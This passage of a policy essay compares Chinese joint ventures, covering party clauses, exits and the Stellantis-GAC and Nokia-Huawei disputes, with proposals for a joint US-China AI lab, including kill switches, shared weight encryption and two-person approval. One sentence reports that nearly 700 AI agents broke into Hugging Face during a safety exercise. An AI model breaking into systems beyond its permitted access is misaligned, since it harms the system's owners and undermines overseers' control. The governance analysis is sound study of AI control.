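Amending a joint venture's articles now takes a two-thirds vote instead of unanimity, so a foreign partner keeps its veto if it holds more than a third of the votes. General Motors, with 44% of SAIC-GM-Wuling, can still block an amendment. EDF, with 30% of the Taishan nuclear plant, cannot if its two Chinese co-owners vote together, unless the articles set a higher threshold. Joint ventures were due to rewrite their articles by the end of 2024, which gave state-owned partners another chance to ask for a party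 clause. Ventures that missed the deadline may still have the old unanimity rule.

The legal argument against a party role has also weakened for some ventures. Laband noted in his guide that the Company Law did not specify what party organisations were for. Article 170 now does so for "state-invested companies", and a Chinese partner with a majority stake could claim that the venture is one. That claim is disputable under the law's definition, because the majority owner is usually a state-owned company and not the government itself. In a venture with equal shares, the foreign side can still argue that Article 18 only requires the company to provide the necessary conditions for party activities.

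### Party clauses in company charters

Lin and Milhaupt provide the best figures on how far companies accepted these clauses, from the articles of association of companies listed on China's stock exchanges from 2015 to 2018. Slightly under 90% of the state-owned firms adopted some kind of party clause, although the policy was mandatory for all of them. Almost 6% of private firms also adopted one, though the policy did not apply to them. These firms tended to have directors or chief executives with political connections.

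Many of the clauses were symbolic. *Response to Request for Comments* (Milhaupt and Lin 2021), a letter to the US stock market regulator, reports that 99% of the adopting firms promised to follow the party's constitution. A clause requiring the board to consult the party committee before major decisions appeared in the articles of 74% of the adopting state-owned firms and 37% of the adopting private ones, or roughly two thirds of all listed state-owned firms and 2% of all listed private firms. Only 41% of the adopting state-owned firms and 14% of the adopting private ones had clauses requiring senior managers to consult the committee.

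State-owned firms with large outside shareholders were less likely to adopt party clauses. A foreign partner is also a large outside shareholder, often with half the votes, which suggests that joint ventures resisted more often than listed firms did. But the study did not cover joint ventures as such, and firms with large outside shareholders may differ from the rest in other ways.

It is also hard to tell from a charter what happens in practice. ISS, a firm that advises investors on how to vote, reviewed 156 proposals to add party organisations to companies' charters (ISS 2017). It recommended voting against 123 of them because it was concerned about the party's influence or a lack of transparency. Most companies did not explain how the party committee and the board would work together on major decisions.

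"Consulting" the committee could mean a short conversation or amount to a veto. Under Article 26 of the Company Law, a shareholder has 60 days to ask a court to cancel a board resolution if the board met or voted in a way that violated the articles of association. If the articles require prior discussion by the party committee, a Chinese partner could argue that a decision made without that discussion is invalid. The committee might then be able to delay a decision by not discussing it.

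### Power without a clause

A party organisation can also influence a venture whose articles do not mention it. Suppose a venture has five Chinese and five foreign directors. The chair is also the party secretary, and two other Chinese directors sit on the party committee. Before a board meeting, the committee discusses the budget and decides against paying for a new model. At the meeting, those three directors vote as the committee decided, even if the foreign directors present new sales forecasts, and the other two Chinese directors are unlikely to oppose their chair.

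The Chinese partner had half the board seats and could have blocked the new model anyway, but the foreign side has lost the chance to persuade individual directors at the meeting. The party committee of the partner's parent company can have the same effect even if the venture has no party unit.

A formal clause can go further because it can cover decisions that belong to the foreign partner. If the contract lets the foreign side choose the head of finance, five Chinese directors cannot block the appointment by voting together. A clause that sends all senior appointments to the party committee first would let the Chinese side delay it. This helps explain why the executive who spoke to Martina resisted new wording in the venture agreement more than the party's existing activities. "Once it is part of the governance, they have direct rights," he said.

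Foreign partners have little legal protection against informal influence. Article 180 of the Company Law requires directors to act in the company's best interests, so a director who followed a party decision that harmed the venture might be in breach. But the foreign partner would have to prove why the director voted that way, and it normally has nobody on the party committee who could testify.

Some foreign companies have accepted a party role in management from the start of a venture. When Dongfeng negotiated its venture with Nissan, it insisted on a senior management post for the chief party representative, with a salary and expenses. Stevenson, citing Richard McGregor's book *The Party*, reports that party schools have taught the venture as a model. Nissan knew who held the post and could negotiate over its duties, which is harder when the party exerts influence through private meetings.

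### What party organisations do in foreign firms

According to official figures in The Diplomat, 70% of China's 106,000 foreign-invested firms had party organisations by 2016, almost the same share as among private companies. These figures do not measure how active the organisations are. They also combine joint ventures, where a state-owned partner can exert pressure, with wholly foreign-owned firms, which have no such partner. Companies disclose little. When Reuters asked 20 large multinationals about party organisations in their Chinese operations, only Samsung and Nokia confirmed having them.

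Martina also interviewed 13 executives from different foreign companies, and eight expressed concern about the party's demands or had noticed more party activity. At one European manufacturer with a joint venture in southern China, the party unit asked for overtime pay for its meetings, which the company refused. The unit then demanded that the company hire more party members, and tried to influence investment decisions. At an American consumer goods company, the unit pushed for a new facility in a district the local government was promoting, and the company built it there. *Against Atrophy* (2019), an article on party organisations in private firms, reports that party representatives in some foreign companies demanded a say in layoffs and promotions.

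Thirteen anonymous executives are too few to show how common such demands were, and those with complaints may have been more willing to talk. The American company might have chosen the same district without the party's advice, since local governments often offer investors good terms.

Several of the executives Martina interviewed considered party units harmless, or even useful for resolving problems with officials. A party member at a large American company in Shanghai said that her unit planted trees, sponsored children and handed out cinema tickets, and took no part in business matters. Stevenson writes that foreign managers had long seen the units as something like social clubs. This is probably true of most of them, because tens of thousands of foreign firms had one and complaints became prominent only when state-owned partners began to ask for formal powers.

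A party unit that organises outings can also influence appointments. In 2016, employees of Dongfeng's venture with Cummins visited the site of the party's first base and posed for photographs in Red Army outfits. The party representative at what was apparently the same venture later described how the party had gained more power over its management.

Even a full record of board votes would not show how much the party organisation changed the board's decisions. When Chinese directors reject an investment, they may be following the party committee, protecting their own company's profits, or both. The clearest evidence of the committee's influence would be a case where the Chinese directors changed their position after it met and their vote cost their company money. Outsiders would need the committee's minutes to identify such a case.

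## How joint ventures end and who keeps the assets

A foreign firm that no longer wants to share decisions with a Chinese partner has five main ways to exit the venture. It can let the contract expire, sell its shares to the partner, sell them to an outsider, ask a court to dissolve the company, or leave the venture to its creditors in bankruptcy. The choice strongly affects who gets the factory but has much less effect on who keeps the know-how.

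### The rules for each exit

When the contract term runs out, either partner can end the venture by declining to renew. According to Chambers, a liquidation committee then notifies the creditors, examines the assets, and pays liquidation costs, wages, taxes and debts before the partners share what is left. Anything a partner contributed as capital belongs to the venture, so a carmaker that contributed a production line cannot simply take it back.

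A working factory is usually worth more than its machines sold separately, so partners often prefer to sell shares. The contract may contain an option to buy or sell. It may also have a deadlock procedure, in which senior representatives of both partners first try to settle the dispute within a fixed period. If they fail, either partner can offer to buy all the other's shares, or to sell all its own, at a stated price. This encourages a fair price if the recipient can choose whether to buy or sell. A partner that offers 2 billion yuan for a half worth 3 billion might have to sell its own half for 2 billion.

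A state-owned partner cannot always sell that quickly. It may need an audit, a valuation, and approval from the agency that supervises state assets, and it may have to sell through a public exchange. These steps make it harder for managers to sell public property cheaply to a friend, but the official valuation may not match the price formula in the contract. China Huaxin listed its half of Nokia Shanghai Bell on an exchange even though Nokia already had an option to buy it.

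The main obstacle to selling to an outsider is usually the right of first refusal, which lets the existing partner buy the shares before anyone else can. According to Xu and colleagues, contracts often also let a small shareholder sell alongside a large one, or let the large shareholder force the small one to sell too. The Company Law lets a minority shareholder ask the company to buy back its shares at a fair price if the controlling shareholder has abused its power and caused serious harm. This is little help in a 50-50 venture, where usually neither partner is the controlling shareholder.

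Partners who cannot agree on any of this can ask a court to dissolve the company. Article 231 of the Company Law allows shareholders with at least 10% of the votes to do so if the company has serious difficulties in its operation or management, its survival would cause shareholders heavy losses, and no other solution exists. Deadlock alone may not meet this test. For example, a board might split five to five over a new model for two years while the factory still earns a profit from the old one. A court might then find that neither partner faces a heavy loss, or that one could still buy out the other.

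In bankruptcy, creditors are paid before shareholders. The partners normally lose the capital they promised to the venture but do not have to pay its remaining debts.

### Stellantis and GAC

The Jeep venture that Stellantis owned equally with GAC went bankrupt. Fiat, now part of Stellantis, founded it with GAC in 2010. It sold 222,300 vehicles in 2017, according to Yicai Global's *Stellantis, GAC's China Jeep JV to File for Bankruptcy*, but only 20,123 Jeeps in 2021. Li (2022) reports on the Chinese business site TMTPost that the two shareholders had put another 4 billion yuan into the venture in less than a year, up to July 2021.

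On 27 January 2022, weeks after China lifted the ownership cap on passenger cars, Stellantis (2022) announced a plan to raise its stake in the joint venture with GAC from 50% to 75%. It said GAC had agreed to work with it on the formalities and that the deal still needed government approval. GAC replied the same evening that it had learned of the announcement from Stellantis's website, according to SMM's *Stellantis unilaterally announced plans to increase its stake in Guangzhou Auto Fick* (2022). WardsAuto's *GAC Rebuffs Stellantis' Chinese Joint Venture Plans* quotes GAC as saying it "deeply regrets that this is not agreed by us".

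Stellantis and GAC announced the end of their joint venture on 18 July 2022. Stellantis cited a "lack of progress" on its plan to take a larger stake and wrote off about €297 million, according to TimesLIVE's *Stellantis terminates China GAC joint venture in U-turn* (2022). Ten days later its chief executive, Carlos Tavares, accused GAC of breaching a binding memorandum of understanding and complained of growing "political influence" in dealings with Chinese partners. GAC said it was "deeply shocked" and that Stellantis had failed to keep its own commitment to the venture, according to Euronews' *GAC hits back at Stellantis over collapse of Chinese JV* (2022).

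The two accounts of the stake contradict each other less than they seem to. GAC had objected in January that the parties had not signed a formal agreement, but a memorandum can oblige companies to complete a deal without transferring any shares itself. The memorandum is not public, so outsiders cannot judge whether GAC broke it. An analyst quoted by SMM called the venture "a complete burden" for GAC, so GAC probably did not object because it valued the business highly. It may have disliked the terms, or the fact that the deal was announced before GAC had its own approvals.

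A 75% stake would probably not have saved the GAC-Stellantis venture. Pandaily's *Joint Venture Between GAC Motor and Stellantis Files for Bankruptcy* (2022) cites GAC as saying normal production had stopped in February. The venture sold 1,861 vehicles in the first half of 2022.

On 31 October both owners approved a bankruptcy filing. CarSifu's *Stellantis Jeep joint venture in China to file for bankruptcy* (2022) put the venture's assets at 7.3 billion yuan and its liabilities at almost 111% of that, a shortfall of about 800 million yuan on paper. When a court in Changsha declared the venture bankrupt in July 2025, it counted only 1.9 billion yuan of assets against more than 8.1 billion of debts, of which 4 billion was undisputed, according to Huang's *GAC-Fiat Chrysler's China JV Is Declared Bankrupt* (2025). No investor had come forward in three years, and five auctions had failed.

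GAC took over the venture's plant in Guangzhou. The other plant, in Changsha, mainly made petrol cars, and by then few potential buyers of the plant wanted to make those. Dou (2025), in *GAC Fiat Chrysler's Changsha Plant Sells at Sixth Auction to Apple Supplier*, reports that Lens Technology, which makes screen glass for iPhones, bought the land and buildings in November 2025. It was the only bidder and paid the opening price of 602 million yuan. A construction contractor bought the equipment for 348 million yuan after 76 bids. The two sales raised 950 million yuan, half of what the administrators had asked for the plant at the first auction in July 2024 and less than a quarter of the undisputed debts.

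Stellantis kept the Jeep brand and continued to serve Jeep customers in China, where it already planned to rely on imports instead of local production. GAC said the bankruptcy would not significantly affect its own operations. Much of the loss therefore fell on the venture's creditors, who had no part in the dispute over the 75% stake.

### TD Tech

Nokia had more trouble leaving TD Tech, although it owned 51% and its partner Huawei 49%. Siemens and Huawei had set up the company in the mid-2000s to build 3G networks for China, and Nokia took over Siemens's majority stake. By 2023, TD Tech made phones and modems, and Jiemian's *Huawei slams New East's decision to buy TD Tech* describes its phones as almost indistinguishable from Huawei's. Nokia told Mobile World Live that it had "no operational activities" with this "legacy joint venture".

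In April 2023 Nokia agreed to sell its 51% stake in TD Tech, its joint venture with Huawei, to New East New Materials, a Chinese maker of inks and adhesives, for 2.1 billion yuan. Huawei objected at once. It accepted that Nokia could sell, but said the buyer had no comparable capabilities and that there was "absolutely no chance" of running TD Tech with it. Nokiamob's *Nokia cancels its 51% stake sale in TD Tech, co-owned by Huawei* reports that Huawei said it could use its right of first refusal, sell its own shares, or end TD Tech's access to licensed technology.

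Exercising its right of first refusal would presumably have cost Huawei about 2.1 billion yuan, while threatening to end the licences cost it nothing and may have been more effective. New East's price valued TD Tech at about 4.1 billion yuan. If losing Huawei's technology had halved that value, New East would have lost more than 1 billion yuan on its purchase. Yicai Global's *China's New East New Materials Falls by Limit* reports that New East's shares fell by 10% after Huawei's statement.

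Nokia cancelled the sale less than five months after announcing it, but still wanted to leave the venture. New East gave its shareholders no reason, so Huawei's part in the cancellation is an inference, though a strong one.

Huawei accepted the next buyers. Developing Telecoms' *Nokia set to sell stake in TD Tech to Chinese consortium* names two state-owned companies from Chengdu and the private investment firm Huagai Capital, all three of which would own TD Tech together with Huawei. Huawei Central's *Huawei and other Chinese operators receive approval on TD Tech acquisition* reports that regulators approved their purchase of 100% of the shares.

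Nokia could sell its majority stake in TD Tech, its joint venture with Huawei, but had little freedom to choose the buyer. *Nokia may be finally set to exit Huawei device JV* cites the South China Morning Post's view that Huawei had long controlled TD Tech in practice. That fits Nokia's accounts, which did not treat TD Tech as a subsidiary. Nokia was the majority owner but depended on Huawei's technology. In Volkswagen's joint ventures in China, the foreign partner once had a similar hold, because only Volkswagen could supply the next car.

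### Token prices and real prices

Some foreign companies have given up their stakes in joint ventures with Chinese carmakers for almost nothing. Suzuki sold its half of a venture with Changan for one yuan in 2018, and Mitsubishi left its venture with GAC for a similarly token price in 2023.

Shares in a failing company can be worth less than nothing to their owner, so a Chinese partner that buys them for one yuan isn't necessarily getting a gift. If GAC had bought Stellantis's half of the Jeep venture for one yuan and kept the company going, it would have had to deal with debts larger than the company's assets, as well as the workers and idle factories. In such a sale, the seller avoids putting in more money and going through a long bankruptcy. The buyer gets a site and perhaps an experienced workforce, which can be a bargain if it has a car to build there.

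A foreign partner can sell its stake in a healthy venture for a large sum. In September 2024, the Chinese technology group Unisplendour raised its stake in H3C, its network equipment joint venture with Hewlett Packard Enterprise, from 51% to 81%. Han Kun Law Offices put the price of the 30% at about $2.14 billion, which values the company at roughly $7.1 billion. Even Danone reportedly received about €300 million for its share of Wahaha after more than two years of lawsuits. The price seems to depend at least as much on the state of the business as on the seller's nationality.

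### How typical these endings are

The best-known endings are not a fair sample. To find out how often ventures fail, researchers would have to follow every venture founded in a given year and record whether it was still running, had become wholly foreign-owned, had passed to the Chinese partner or had closed.

The falling share of equity joint ventures in foreign investment does not show how many foreign firms bought out an existing partner.

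Survival rates can mislead too. Shanghai Bell ended as a joint venture after 42 years, when Nokia bought the remaining stake, while Qualcomm's Huaxintong closed after about three. A study that counted both as terminations would treat a completed buyout and an early failure the same. Long survival doesn't prove success either, since General Motors and Honda renewed their Chinese ventures after sales collapsed.

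### What each side can take back

The assets of a joint venture differ in how easily a partner can recover them:

| Asset | Who usually has it afterwards | Can the original owner recover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Plant | The venture, or whoever buys it | Yes, by buying it |
| Brand | Its registered owner | Yes, if the owner only licensed it |
| Staff | The employer they choose | Only if they agree to move |
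| Licensed technology | The licensor, but the venture may have copies | The right to use it, but not reliably every copy |
| Know-how | Everyone who learned it | No |

When one partner clearly owns a brand, as with Jeep, it can be simple to decide who keeps it. This was much harder at Wahaha because the transfer of the trademark was unfinished. Where staff will go is less predictable. Xu and colleagues note that employment contracts in China do not move automatically with a business, so each employee must agree to a new one. A partner that buys the factory may lose its best engineers to a competitor.

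Inventions made during the venture can cause more trouble than those the partners brought to it. If the contract doesn't cover ownership, an invention that the venture's employees make using its resources generally belongs to the venture. When the venture is liquidated, the liquidators have the invention valued, and the partners may divide the rights, sell them to someone else or let them lapse. A foreign firm that expects to get the rights to improvements on its own design therefore needs to put that in the contract.

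When a licence ends, the licensee loses the right to use the technology, but the files it stored and the knowledge it gained remain. Hygon still had AMD's processor design after their technical cooperation stopped. A licensor can demand that a former partner return drawings and delete files, but it may be unable to check every computer. It has even less control over what engineers remember, such as why a part has a certain shape or which production methods failed.

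A promise not to compete can limit how a partner uses this knowledge, at least for a while. But Xu and colleagues warn that Chinese competition authorities may object if the promise covers more activities, a larger area or a longer period than the venture needs. A foreign firm therefore cannot count on a permanent ban to keep its former partner out of the venture's business.

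## Would a joint AI lab behave like these ventures?

A foreign firm usually cannot take back what a former partner has learned. This was a disadvantage for Kawasaki and Westinghouse, but *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) proposes a lab where American and Chinese researchers would learn each other's methods on purpose, so that neither country gains a decisive lead.

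### Four proposals

Goldstein, a philosopher, and Salib, a law professor, start from the danger of a race. If one country is about to gain an unbeatable military advantage from AI, its rival has a reason to attack first. The United States and Russia reduced a similar danger by agreeing to limit their nuclear weapons. But a country that gave up advanced AI would also lose the medicines, inventions and economic growth it might bring. Goldstein and Salib therefore look for a way to give both countries the technology at the same time.

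An AI model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers learned in training, so anyone who copies the weights has the model. The leading country could give its model to the other at almost no cost. But it could also hand over an inferior model and keep a better one secret. Goldstein and Salib propose making the joint lab the best in the world, so that any country using its models knows they are the most advanced.

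Under the proposal, two leading labs, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, would merge into one called "OpenSeek". The American and Chinese governments would direct their AI investment to it. The lab would train one base model and adapt it into an American and a Chinese version. The two countries would split the computing power for running AI roughly equally, because a country with few chips can run only a few copies of even the best model.

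The other proposals give China a smaller role. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) models its project on Intelsat, through which many countries jointly owned communications satellites. The project would build AGI, defined as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. The United States would have 52% of the votes, and eight other founders, including Britain, Japan and Germany, would share 15%.

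Under the philosopher Nick Bostrom's open global investment model, one or more companies would develop AI, and people and governments around the world could buy shares in them. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, Oxford, 2025) proposes a partnership of "bridge powers", countries with strong researchers and industries that cannot keep up with the United States and China on their own.

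| Proposal | China's place | Private shareholders' place |
|---|---|---|
| Goldstein and Salib | Equal partner | Not specified |
| Forethought | Not a founder, but may buy a stake | May buy equity, without votes |
| Open global investment | May buy shares, perhaps up to 20% | Own the company and vote |
| Abecassis and colleagues | Outside the partnership | Not specified |

Forethought leaves China out of the founding group because it presumes the United States would refuse, and leaves Taiwan out to make China more likely to join later. Companies and non-founding countries could buy 23% of the equity. Even if China bought all of it, the founders would still hold 67%, just enough for the two-thirds majority that major decisions require, so China would have no veto. China would also have to stop training frontier models (the most advanced ones) for AI research outside the project.

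Under open global investment, shares with extra votes might go only to citizens of countries that accept a common framework for responsible AI. Chinese investors could then earn profits but have little control.

### Five decisions at OpenSeek

Only Goldstein and Salib would make China an equal owner, so their proposed lab is the best one to compare with the industrial ventures. They do not say how its board would work or where the lab would be. Suppose the lab has ten directors, five appointed by each side, and data centres in both countries.

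During a training run at the Chinese site, AI agents could break into an outside computer system. The risk is realistic, since VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* cites a report that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise. If the American directors wanted to pause the run and the Chinese directors wanted to continue with closer monitoring, the board would split five to five. The run would then continue if stopping it required a majority, but it would stop at the end of the current stage if the board had to approve each new one.

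The Taishan nuclear plant is the closest case to a joint AI lab. EDF would have shut down the leaking reactor under its French procedures, but it had to leave the decision to the joint venture. If a joint lab worked the same way, whoever operates the site would decide when to pause. EDF had only a 30% stake, but it could not have ordered a shutdown even with half the votes.

Forethought proposes giving each founder's leaders a kill switch they could use alone, which would solve part of this problem. But either side could also use its switch as leverage in an unrelated dispute, and neither switch would stop a copy of the model running somewhere else. The joint lab would have one advantage over Taishan, because a pause would hold back both countries equally, as long as neither had a secret programme.

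A vote on the lab's head could end in the same kind of tie. Judging by Arm China's experience with Allen Wu, removing a head who held the company seal could be hard even if both sides agreed to it. At an AI lab, the administrator accounts that control the computers and model weights might matter more than a seal. The lab could require one person from each side to approve important commands, so that a dismissed head could not act alone.

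If the lab were a Chinese company under state control, the party committee might also oppose the American side's candidate, as reportedly happened at Cummins's venture with Dongfeng.

AMD's venture is the relevant case for storing the model weights. Hygon kept AMD's processor design after their technical cooperation ended, so a government with a full copy of the weights would probably keep it if the joint lab ended. Goldstein and Salib want both countries to have the model, but they do not say whether each would hold the base model's weights or only use its own version on the lab's servers. A country that relied on servers in the other country could have its access cut off. With its own copy of the weights, either government could remove the safeguards or adapt the model for weapons. The joint lab's safety rules would cover only the lab's own work, just as GE's votes at Aviage cannot control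 what AVIC does elsewhere.

Forethought suggests encrypting the weights and giving each founder a part, so that two thirds of the founders would have to agree to unlock them. With only two owners, both would have to agree, and each could deny the other a model that its economy or armed forces relied on. The lab would also normally have to decrypt a model to run it, which would give the data centre's operator a chance to copy it. Arm faced a similar risk with the designs on its Chinese venture's computers.

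The equal split of computing power would depend on export licences. Abecassis and colleagues measure countries' computing power in equivalents of the H100, an Nvidia AI chip. In October 2025 the United States had 1,079,000 of these and China had 231,000. An equal split would give each country 655,000, nearly triple what China had. These figures include computing power used for training, so the amount that Goldstein and Salib want to split would be smaller.

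Current American policy moves in the opposite direction. The most advanced chip that China can buy under licence is the H200, a second-tier Nvidia chip, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A lab could not easily avoid this limit by renting chips in third countries, because on 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department announced a rule to stop Chinese firms from using advanced American chips in data centres there. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that the rule requires licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts companies based in the United States.

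A founding agreement could include the necessary licences. But judging by the AMD case, the US government might later withdraw them, which would stop future deliveries without recovering anything already in China. The United States would be both an owner of the lab and the regulator of its supplies, a double role the Chinese state had in many of the industrial ventures.

The last decision is how one side leaves. Nokia ended the joint ownership of Shanghai Bell by using an agreed option to buy its partner's shares. A lab could write such an option into its contract, but neither government would be likely to let the other buy the whole lab. A better prediction, based on AMD's case, is that each side would keep what it already had. The lab would split by country, with each keeping the data centres on its territory, a copy of the weights and the researchers who chose to stay.

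Suppose the lab's next model were 12 months away and the United States could build the same model alone in 14. By leaving, the United States would get the model two months later but have it to itself, at least for a while. China would be less tempted to leave as long as it had fewer chips. Splitting computing power equally would make leaving less attractive to the United States, but the United States would have to give up its advantage first.

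### How far the comparison holds

The industrial ventures spread technology slowly and only in part, but a finished AI model can spread to another country as soon as someone copies its weights. The studies of carmakers are therefore a poor guide to how fast such a model would spread.

These ventures are a better guide to how the ability to build the next model would spread. Shanghai Volkswagen assembled the Santana for years without learning to design its successor, and a country could likewise run a model without knowing how to train a better one. Abecassis and colleagues note that leading AI labs rely mainly on trade secrets rather than patents, so staff who changed jobs would take much of this knowledge with them. Most people who left the car ventures for Chinese carmakers joined companies other than their venture's Chinese partner. If AI researchers behave similarly, a joint lab would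 also spread its methods to companies that neither government had chosen to help.

Sharing is the purpose of a joint lab, so disputes like Kawasaki's over the CRH380A should be less common. The greater danger is that one side would share too little, for example by keeping its best researchers in a secret programme, much as Wahaha's founder had companies outside the venture. A large AI data centre is probably harder to hide than a bottling plant, but inspectors would need access to government and military sites. American diplomats could not even check the machine tools in Nanchang.

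Both governments would have a stake in the lab, whereas in most of the industrial ventures a private foreign firm dealt with a state-backed Chinese partner. The United States could respond to Chinese pressure with pressure of its own. That might discourage abuse, but it could also turn an argument over a manager into a diplomatic dispute. Taishan also had state ownership on both sides, and this did not give EDF control.

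Many leading Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek, are private. Jiang and colleagues found that private partners learned more from joint ventures than state-owned ones did. Party units in private firms also normally have no formal role in decisions. These differences between private and state-owned partners would shrink under Goldstein and Salib's plan, because the Chinese government would help fund the lab and would probably want a say in return.

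Foreign carmakers accepted the drawbacks of a partner because they wanted to sell cars in China. An American AI company would not need a joint lab to earn money at home, so China could not use access to its market to get better terms. But the partners would also have no large Chinese profits to keep them together during a quarrel. They would stay mainly because they feared a race, which is a strong reason only for a government that believes the race is dangerous.

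The comparison is closest on physical and legal control. The lab's chips would be on some country's territory, its staff would be subject to national laws, and only national authorities could enforce its contract there. Danone likewise needed a Chinese court to enforce its Stockholm award. If a tribunal ruled against one of the lab's two governments, that government would have to enforce the ruling against itself. Taishan, AMD and Arm China are therefore better evidence about a joint lab than the figures on car quality.

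### TikTok's US venture

TikTok is a more recent comparison, with the roles reversed. The video app belonged to ByteDance, a private Chinese company, and in 2024 the US Congress passed a law requiring ByteDance to sell the American business or face a ban. Korea JoongAng Daily's *TikTok seals deal for new U.S. joint venture to avoid ban* (2026) reports that ByteDance kept 19.9% of the new venture. American and other investors hold 80.1%, including 15% each for the cloud company Oracle, the private equity firm Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi investor MGX.

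ByteDance kept its most valuable technology, the algorithm that recommends videos, and licenses it to TikTok's US joint venture, which retrains it on American users' data and stores it in Oracle's cloud. Goldstein and Salib's plan for two national versions of one base model is similar. But PetaPixel's *TikTok Secures Its US Future by Creating New Joint Venture* (2026) points out that the 2024 law bans cooperation between ByteDance and the American business on operating such an algorithm, so it is unclear whether the licence is lawful.

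ByteDance's position is also stronger than its stake suggests. In September 2025, Reuters reported, citing sources, that a division wholly owned by ByteDance would keep the advertising and e-commerce, while the venture would receive part of the revenue for its services. Jacobs reports in *TikTok's long-running US saga ends with a deal that averts a ban* that Vice President JD Vance valued the venture at about $14 billion. Analysts had valued TikTok's wider American business at $35 billion to $50 billion. The gap may exist because ByteDance kept the most profitable parts, but the threat of a ban could also have lowered the price.

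A White House official told Reuters that both governments had approved the deal. Trump thanked Xi Jinping, China's president, and said Xi "could have gone the other way". Private ownership evidently did not keep the Chinese government out of the decision, and it probably would not do so at a lab that included DeepSeek.

The American government forced TikTok's foreign owner to give up its majority stake in the app's American business. Bostrom's model would require the United States to promise foreign shareholders in an AI company that it would never do the same to them, and investors who remember TikTok might doubt that promise.

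The treatment of TikTok also shows how much depends on the administration in office. Trump chose not to enforce the sale-or-ban law while the parties negotiated. In July 2026 government lawyers concluded that a separate ban on TikTok on government devices no longer applied. In *bytedance*, a collection of Techdirt blog posts by Masnick, Bode and Gellis, Masnick objects that ByteDance still owns part of the business. Another administration could read such ownership rules more strictly, and a joint lab would face the same uncertainty.

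The TikTok venture is only a partial test, because a system that recommends videos is much less powerful than a frontier AI model. It is also less than a year old, and its owners have published few of the terms. So far, it mainly shows that two rival governments can approve a technology licence when one of them has threatened a ban.

### What the US–China dialogue has produced

The two governments have started to discuss AI safety, but not a joint lab. China's commerce ministry told Global Times that their first AI dialogue took place during trade talks in the United States in September 2026 (*China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan, and they did not discuss chip export controls (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). Days later, both governments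 announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which set the next exchange for November.

Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety and for AI to remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day, Bessent said the presidents had agreed that humans must be involved in any major military decision that uses AI.

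Trump also announced "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no details of their content, timing or enforcement. The announcement was still a change from September, when he said he was reluctant to add guardrails.

None of these agreements involves sharing models or chips. The tighter American chip rule took effect on the day the presidents met. At the press briefing where he announced the guardrails, Trump said he would not let American companies build data centres abroad. Taken literally, that would rule out a joint lab with an American-built site in China and conflict with Forethought's plan to put half of its project's data centres outside the United States.

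The experts VOA interviewed did not expect the talks to cover technological cooperation. Even the incident channel still needs groundwork. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said each government would first have to require its own AI companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which ones to pass on. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the September agreements might already be close to the limit of what relations allow. The agreement on military decisions goes a little further, but it is a promise about each country's own conduct and gives neither country access to the other's technology.

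### The strongest replies

Goldstein and Salib can answer that a joint lab only has to be better than a race. Volkswagen and SAIC have stayed together for more than forty years despite disputes over parts, models and other partners. A joint lab could still be worth having, even if it were slow and its partners quarrelled, if it kept either country from fearing a sudden defeat.

This is a strong reply if the lab survives. If it broke up, the two countries would have similar models and could start racing again. Goldstein and Salib would expect this equality to reduce the danger, because neither side could dominate the other. But equality might also convince both sides that they could win. McGuire argues that cooperation is harder now because China is close enough to the United States to believe it can catch up. The industrial ventures offer little evidence on this question, because a car company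 that loses its partner does not fear a military attack.

Goldstein and Salib also argue that a joint lab would have more time for safety, since neither country would worry that caution would let the other get ahead. But their plan merges only two companies, so the lab would still face pressure from other AI companies unless it stayed far ahead of them or governments restricted them. Forethought's proposal addresses this more directly by having the project's members ban frontier training runs outside it. A similar ban in the United States and China would protect the joint lab from competitors, but it would leave both countries dependent on an organisation that either owner could disrupt.

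Politics can change quickly, which is the best answer to the objection that current politics rules out a joint lab. Forethought wants to work out a detailed plan now in case governments suddenly come to believe that AGI is close, since they might then accept terms they would reject today. Trump's move towards joint guardrails, after he had resisted new ones in September, is a small example of such a change. But a government that expected AGI soon would also have more to gain from seizing the data centres on its territory, which could make a joint lab harder to sustain.

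Supporters could also use the ventures' failures to design a better lab. It could stop a training run unless both sides agreed to continue, require two people to approve access to the weights, and deliver chips in stages as each side kept its promises. These rules would protect better against managers acting alone than against a government determined to take over a site. The governments could instead begin with a joint centre that tested each country's models without receiving their weights. That would be much less risky, but it would not give both countries equal access to the best AI, which is why Goldstein and Salib want a joint lab.
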